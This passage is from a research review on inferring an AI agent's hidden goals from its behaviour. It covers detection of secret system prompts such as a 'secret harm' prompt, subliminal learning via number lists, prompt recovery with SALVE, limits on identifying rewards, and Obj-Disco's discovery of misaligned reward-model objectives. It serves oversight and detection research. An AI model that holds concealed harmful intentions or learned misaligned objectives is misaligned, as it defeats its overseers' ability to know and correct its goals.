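### Results, including the weak ones

Amram also asked two models, Olmo Instruct and GPT-4.1, which of two system prompts had produced each answer, and added up their scores in the same way. When the choice was between the secret harm prompt and no hidden prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and Olmo 0.36. Other tests used prompts telling the model to love owls, eagles or trains, and some had it continue lists of numbers instead of answering questions. Those tests follow earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number lists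 from another model can pick up that model's preferences. The table shows the AUC with 30 outputs.

| Hidden prompts compared | Output | Base model, measured | Better of the two models asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm / none | Answers | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm / secret friend | Answers | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Secret harm / secret friend | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Owls / trains | Answers | 0.96 | 0.87 |
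| Owls / trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls / none | Answers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Owls / none | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Owls / eagles | Answers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Owls / eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The base model inferred nothing about secret intentions from numbers. Its ability to tell owl prompts from eagle prompts using answers seems to depend on vocabulary or style, since the AUC fell to 0.56 when the prompts also prohibited mentioning the animal. An AUC far below 0.5, such as 0.21, means that the model's output contains evidence but points the wrong way. An observer would need labelled examples to know to reverse it.

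Asking might do better than this comparison suggests. The two models saw one answer at a time and had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason first. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025.

With six possible hidden prompts instead of two, the base model picked the right one 50 per cent of the time from ten answers and 56 per cent from 30, against 17 per cent for guessing. The generating model identified every prompt from ten answers. The models that were asked to pick the prompt stayed at chance, mostly because they tended to pick "no prompt" whatever the answers were. The base model has a similar bias. It gives any chat model's answer the highest probability after a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, so Amram had to leave that description off the list.

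### Controls

A header might separate two sets of answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To check this, Amram scored each pair of models with headers written for other pairs. The headers about animals and trains hardly separated secret harm from no prompt, and no other pair of headers correctly separated secret harm from secret friendship. The owl results are less specific, because headers about eagles or trains separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones as well as the owl header did. Correcting for answer length made little difference.

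Vague headers are less reliable. A header saying only that the assistant has a hidden intention and no opportunity to act on it matched the specific header at separating secretly harmful answers from those given without a system prompt, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, though the owl prompt involves no secret, and in a direct comparison the owl-loving answers looked more like the product of a hidden intention than the secretly harmful ones did. This header seems mainly to detect that the model received some system prompt, which may also explain part of the headline result of 0.94. The comparison between secret harm and secret friendship is better evidence that the method detects the prompt's content, because both prompts have the same form.

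The exact wording of the description matters less than the strength of the hidden prompt. For owls against trains, the AUC stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 when Amram reworded the headers, but fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 when the hidden prompts mentioned only a fascination or a favourite.

### Other model families and distilled students

The inverse models for hidden prompts lost much of their accuracy on models they had not trained on, but measuring with a base model loses less. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, from a different developer, separated secret harm from no prompt in Olmo's answers with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. In the other direction, Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own. The chat models did not transfer as well. Given the exact system prompts, Qwen's chat model reached an AUC of 0.61 on Olmo's answers, and Olmo's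 reached 0.73 on Qwen's. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while further training makes chat models differ more. However, Olmo's base model did only about as well as its chat model at separating secret harm from secret friendship in Qwen's answers, with an AUC of 0.68.

The evidence also remains after distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. Amram fine-tuned copies of Olmo Instruct on the filtered answers and then questioned these students with no hidden prompt. The base model separated students of the secretly harmful model from students of the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, while the asked models scored at most 0.54. Yet the harmful model's students gave no more harmful answers than the others when doing harm was easy. A high score may therefore reflect where a model's training data came from without showing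 that the model has the described goal. The experiment trained only one student of each kind.

### Finding a goal that is not on the list

Scoring can only rank the hypotheses that the observer has written down, so if the true prompt is missing, another still ranks first. Each new hypothesis also adds computation. Scoring 30 answers under 1,000 hypotheses takes 30,000 runs of the base model, whereas an inverse model such as PILS generates a prompt in one run without needing a list of hypotheses.

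A language model could write the list of hypotheses. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a person's mental state, removes the unlikely ones and estimates the probabilities for Bayesian inference over the rest. This depends on the behaviour suggesting the right hypothesis, but numbers generated by an owl-loving model don't suggest that the model loves owls.

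Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the prompt directly. Suppose a model answers many unrelated queries under one system prompt. By the same argument that justifies training an inverse model by cross-entropy, no other prompt predicts those answers better, on average, than the true one. The observer can therefore look for the prompt that fits best, adjusting the prompt instead of a network's weights. The search method, SALVE, has three steps:

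1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the recorded answers as well as possible.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. It builds up the text sentence by sentence, trying 16 continuations of each of the four best versions and keeping those that best predict a sample of the answers.

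The researchers tested SALVE on 10,000 number lists from a model prompted to love an animal. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts and saw how well each one fitted, it produced sensible instructions about continuing number sequences but never named the animal. Search methods that swap individual tokens found prompts that predicted the numbers better than an empty prompt did, but these were gibberish, so an observer could learn nothing about the goal from them.

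SALVE needs no list and no labelled examples, but it needs the model's weights, thousands of outputs and a new search for every hidden prompt. Its guarantee assumes that the model doing the search is the one that produced the data. The recovered prompts can include invented details. For example, one about sycophancy also mentioned being judgemental about carbs. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data built to carry a hidden trait.

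### When labelled examples are still necessary

Training an inverse model requires labelled examples, which an observer can generate by running the target model. If the observer has only a record of the model's outputs, measuring with a base model may be the best choice, provided the list of suspected prompts is short.

Even after measuring, such an observer lacks a reliable probability. With equal priors, a true log-likelihood ratio of Λ would give hypothesis A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−Λ)), but the base model's scores greatly overstate the evidence. For secret harm against no prompt, a total score of 5 over 30 answers would imply a probability of 99 per cent, but in Amram's data it corresponds to about 24 per cent. This problem does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

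Amram corrected the scores by prompting the target model with each hypothesis, collecting its answers and fitting a scale and an offset to them. Corrections fitted to another model's answers or to a different pair of hypotheses did not work. Calibration therefore requires labelled examples from the target model, the same data an observer would use to train an inverse model. Both uses assume that a model given a goal in a prompt behaves like one that acquired the same goal in training, and Amram's experiments do not test this.

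## What behaviour cannot reveal about a goal

Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be room A or room B. The paths to the two rooms share an eight-step corridor, then separate for the last two steps. Agents walk down the corridor in the same way whichever room is their goal, so the correct posterior probability of each room stays at one half until the ninth step.

During those eight steps, no classifier can average more than 50 per cent accuracy, however much data it trains on. If researchers test the classifier after every step, its average accuracy can't exceed (8 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 10 = 60 per cent. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the largest probability in the posterior, averaged over trajectories. Accuracy on partly seen trajectories is therefore hard to judge without knowing how soon the paths part. A score of 60 per cent is the best possible in this building but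 would be poor in one where the paths part at the entrance.

In the corridor, the observer only has to wait. Some goals never lead to different behaviour, however long the observer watches.

### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has faced this problem since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early work on it in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour at all. Potential shaping produces less obvious cases. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends, and define a new reward

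R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

Suppose a person is walking to the shop, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Entering the park on the first step now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. Staying forever instead subtracts 0.5 per step, which also totals 4.5 after discounting. The new reward seems to describe someone who loves arriving in the park and hates leaving it, while the original describes someone who doesn't care about the park. Both take the same walks, so we can't tell them apart, however many walks we record.

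*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result in the observer's application. Potential shaping passes this test when the observer wants to find the best behaviour, even in a town with a different layout, because it never changes which behaviour is optimal.

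Other ambiguities become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a button lights a red lamp or a green lamp with equal probability. Pressing it is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for red and 0 for green, or 0 for red and 10 for green. If someone rewires the button so that the red lamp lights 80 per cent of the time, a press is worth 8 under the first reward and 2 under the second, and the agent's behaviour may now depend on which reward it has. Behaviour also provides no evidence about the reward for something the agent has never been able to do, such as walking through a locked door.

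Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. This applies to every inverse model, because it computes its answer from behaviour. If two rewards produce the same trajectories, a well-trained network can only return their relative frequency in its training data. Using a short list of candidate goals avoids this ambiguity only by leaving out other goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

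### Goals and irrationality

Inferring a goal also requires an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions, such as that it mostly chooses plans that take little effort. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without such an assumption, behaviour cannot rule out any reward. They use the term planner for whatever connects an agent's reward to its behaviour, including its biases and mistakes. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

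Many of the earlier methods assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so only the product of β and the value affects behaviour. An agent with β = 1 that values the shop at 2 acts just like one with β = 2 that values it at 1. Both also act like an agent with β = −1 that values the shop at −2, which hates the shop and reliably acts against its own interests. The recorded walks fit all three explanations equally well, although people dismiss the last one at once.

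Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent's goal can't be identified by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour, as scientists often do when several explanations fit equally well. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation of the agent's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of that behaviour. Several useless explanations come close to this minimum. One combines the planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would be longer than either, and reversing both the wishes and the planner would barely change its length. Someone could design a programming language in which the realistic account is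 shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not happen in a reasonable language.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't reveal its goal, because an agent with both the reward and the planner reversed would behave the same way as the original in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply.

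Researchers choose the training agents' goals, so a learned inverse model can learn from labelled examples how those agents' actions relate to their goals. But the observer still has to assume that the same relation holds for a new agent, and can't check that from the new agent's behaviour alone.

### How far assumptions and experiments help

Observers can narrow down the possible goals by making reasonable assumptions and running experiments. Assuming that the agent is competent rules out the possibility that it hates the shop but always goes there. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if the agent always acts optimally, an observer can work out its reward by watching it in a set of environments that covers every possible effect of its actions. This leaves open only an added constant and a positive scaling factor, which don't affect which actions are best. An observer who can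 rewire the button can find out which lamp the agent likes. In the corridor, an observer could visibly lock room A and see whether the agent still walks on.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, accept that such experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only if the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, which they think unlikely for language models. In their own experiments, GPT-OSS-20B did not always act optimally. They gave it a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In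 other grids, where two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that the model's goals include getting keys as well as reaching the goal square. It is at least as plausible that the model associates keys with progress and pursues them by mistake. Removing the door was useful because it revealed a tendency that the original task hid. But deciding whether the key is a goal or a distraction still requires an assumption about the model's competence.

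### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that chooses actions using a world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume the agent maximises its expected utility according to this model, and that the observer can see this utility. They also assume the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. They ask which actions the observer can rule out in a different environment.

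In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. In 40 per cent of patients, blood pressure is naturally at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that brings everyone to that level. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond at this blood pressure, so the AI's world model could predict that treatment 1 will work for anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. They construct two world models that fit the data equally well and lead to opposite choices.

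The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other treatment's worst possible result. With the same success rates, this would happen if more than two-thirds of patients naturally had that blood pressure. Behaviour is therefore more informative about new environments that resemble common situations in the old one. Data from additional environments also narrow the range of possible results.

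The table shows how the result depends on what the observer knows. Each figure is a lower bound on how much better the AI might believe one treatment to be than the other. A figure of −1 means the data provide no information, and a figure above zero would rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs are exact, and everyone will have this blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
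| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The cause of the change is unknown, but 90% of patients will have this blood pressure | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Something about blood pressure will change | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row holds for any agent and any data. If the observer knows which part of the environment will change but nothing about how it will change, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. The third row covers an agent that pursues something other than the utility the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to that utility, the bounds again fall to −1.

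These are worst-case limits, because they allow for every world model that fits the data. Agents trained in similar ways may differ much less than that, so an observer with experience of such agents may predict them well, though without a guarantee.

### The goal an agent was given and the goal it pursues

An inverse model is trained to predict the goal that researchers gave the agent, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the assigned and learned goals differ when agents train on one goal and then another.

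They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a goal object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze was new, but the goal object stayed the same for 3 million training steps. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. To find out what each agent pursued, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that the agents had never seen, with 100 attempts per pair.

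The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's pairs. In 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. But the choices often didn't match the last goal the agent was given. They generally depended more on shape than colour. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on the red cross.

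Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of values for its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, cross at 0.5 and diamond stays at 1. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although its latest goal was a red cross.

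Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Given an agent's training history, it correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 88 per cent of pairs. A version that ignored the first stage of training was correct for 77 per cent. These results cover 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. When Brown and Young left out attempts in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79 and 72 per cent. The gap is probably larger for agents trained in two stages, because the average includes agents that had no earlier goal for the second version to ignore. The experiment used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in other settings.

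In mazes where the goal is the only object, an agent that wants red crosses behaves just like one that wants any cross or anything red. An inverse model trained on such mazes can learn the label "red cross" perfectly without distinguishing between these agents. Adding mazes with two objects would not correct the labels. The network would learn that agents labelled "red cross" sometimes head for blue diamonds, and would output "red cross" when one did so. That output is correct about training, but it would mislead an observer who wanted to know where the agent was going. Researchers could label each agent with its measured preferences instead, but Brown and Young's test takes 27,600 attempts per agent.

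Even if an inverse model recovers, word for word, an instruction from a hidden prompt, that doesn't show that the language model was following it.

### Objectives that no prompt contains

A language model also acquires tendencies from training that no prompt states. Developers often train models to earn a high score from a reward model, a second network that rates responses. The reward model may favour things its developers didn't intend, such as length. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that describes such a reward in words. It needs much more than behaviour, because it uses copies of the model saved at several points during training and the reward for each response.

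1. A language model compares responses from successive copies and suggests objectives that might explain how they changed, such as "increase response length".
2. Another language model scores the responses on each suggested objective.
3. The method keeps the objective that best explains the part of the reward still unexplained, provided that different judges score it consistently and the scores follow a steady trend over training.
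4. It repeats these steps, concentrating on the prompts where its current explanation works worst.

The result is a weighted list of objectives. Chen and colleagues tested these lists on rewards built from three known objectives and on existing reward models. They trained a new model on the recovered objectives, and in every setting it earned over 90 per cent as much of the original reward as a model trained on that reward directly. This is good evidence that the recovered objectives encourage similar behaviour, but weaker evidence that they are the right ones, since different objectives can favour the same responses.

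Another check used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 59 per cent of 34 runs, Obj-Disco listed at least one objective that a language model judge rated as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts. Simply asking a language model for a list of objectives never produced a misaligned one. Chen and colleagues read responses from the trained model to confirm that the behaviour was present. The other 41 per cent of runs listed no misaligned objective, so a single run could easily miss the problem.

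Tests with people gave positive but modest results. Participants saw example responses chosen to illustrate an objective and picked the matching description from four. They were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when the examples were random. Other participants saw a response from the original model and chose the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 36 per cent of the time, those from the models trained on two rival methods' objectives 27 and 17 per cent, and the one from the model without this training 21 per cent.

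Obj-Disco explains the reward, so its list, like a training label, mainly describes what the model was given to pursue. It also requires scores to follow a trend over training, which adds some evidence that the model's behaviour changed in that direction.

### Whether there is a goal at all

An inverse model with a softmax output gives its candidate goals probabilities that add up to one, even if the behaviour comes from something with no goal, such as a leaf blowing in the wind. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure whether a system acts as if it has a goal. They compare how well its actions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing some reward with a certain degree of reliability and the hypothesis that it is acting at random. The score is the difference between the actions' average log-probabilities under the two hypotheses.

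In one example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting hypothesis about its goal gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random movement gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because under this measure minimising a reward is as goal-directed as maximising it.

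The goal-directedness score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If these include the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score, since its goal could be to perform those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

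A lack of ability can also look like the lack of a goal. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS made fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and had more walls, although its instructions were always to reach the goal square. The researchers therefore also examined the model's activations, from which they could decode a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal, and some of its planned moves. Its actions were broadly consistent with that map, which suggests that some of its mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid.
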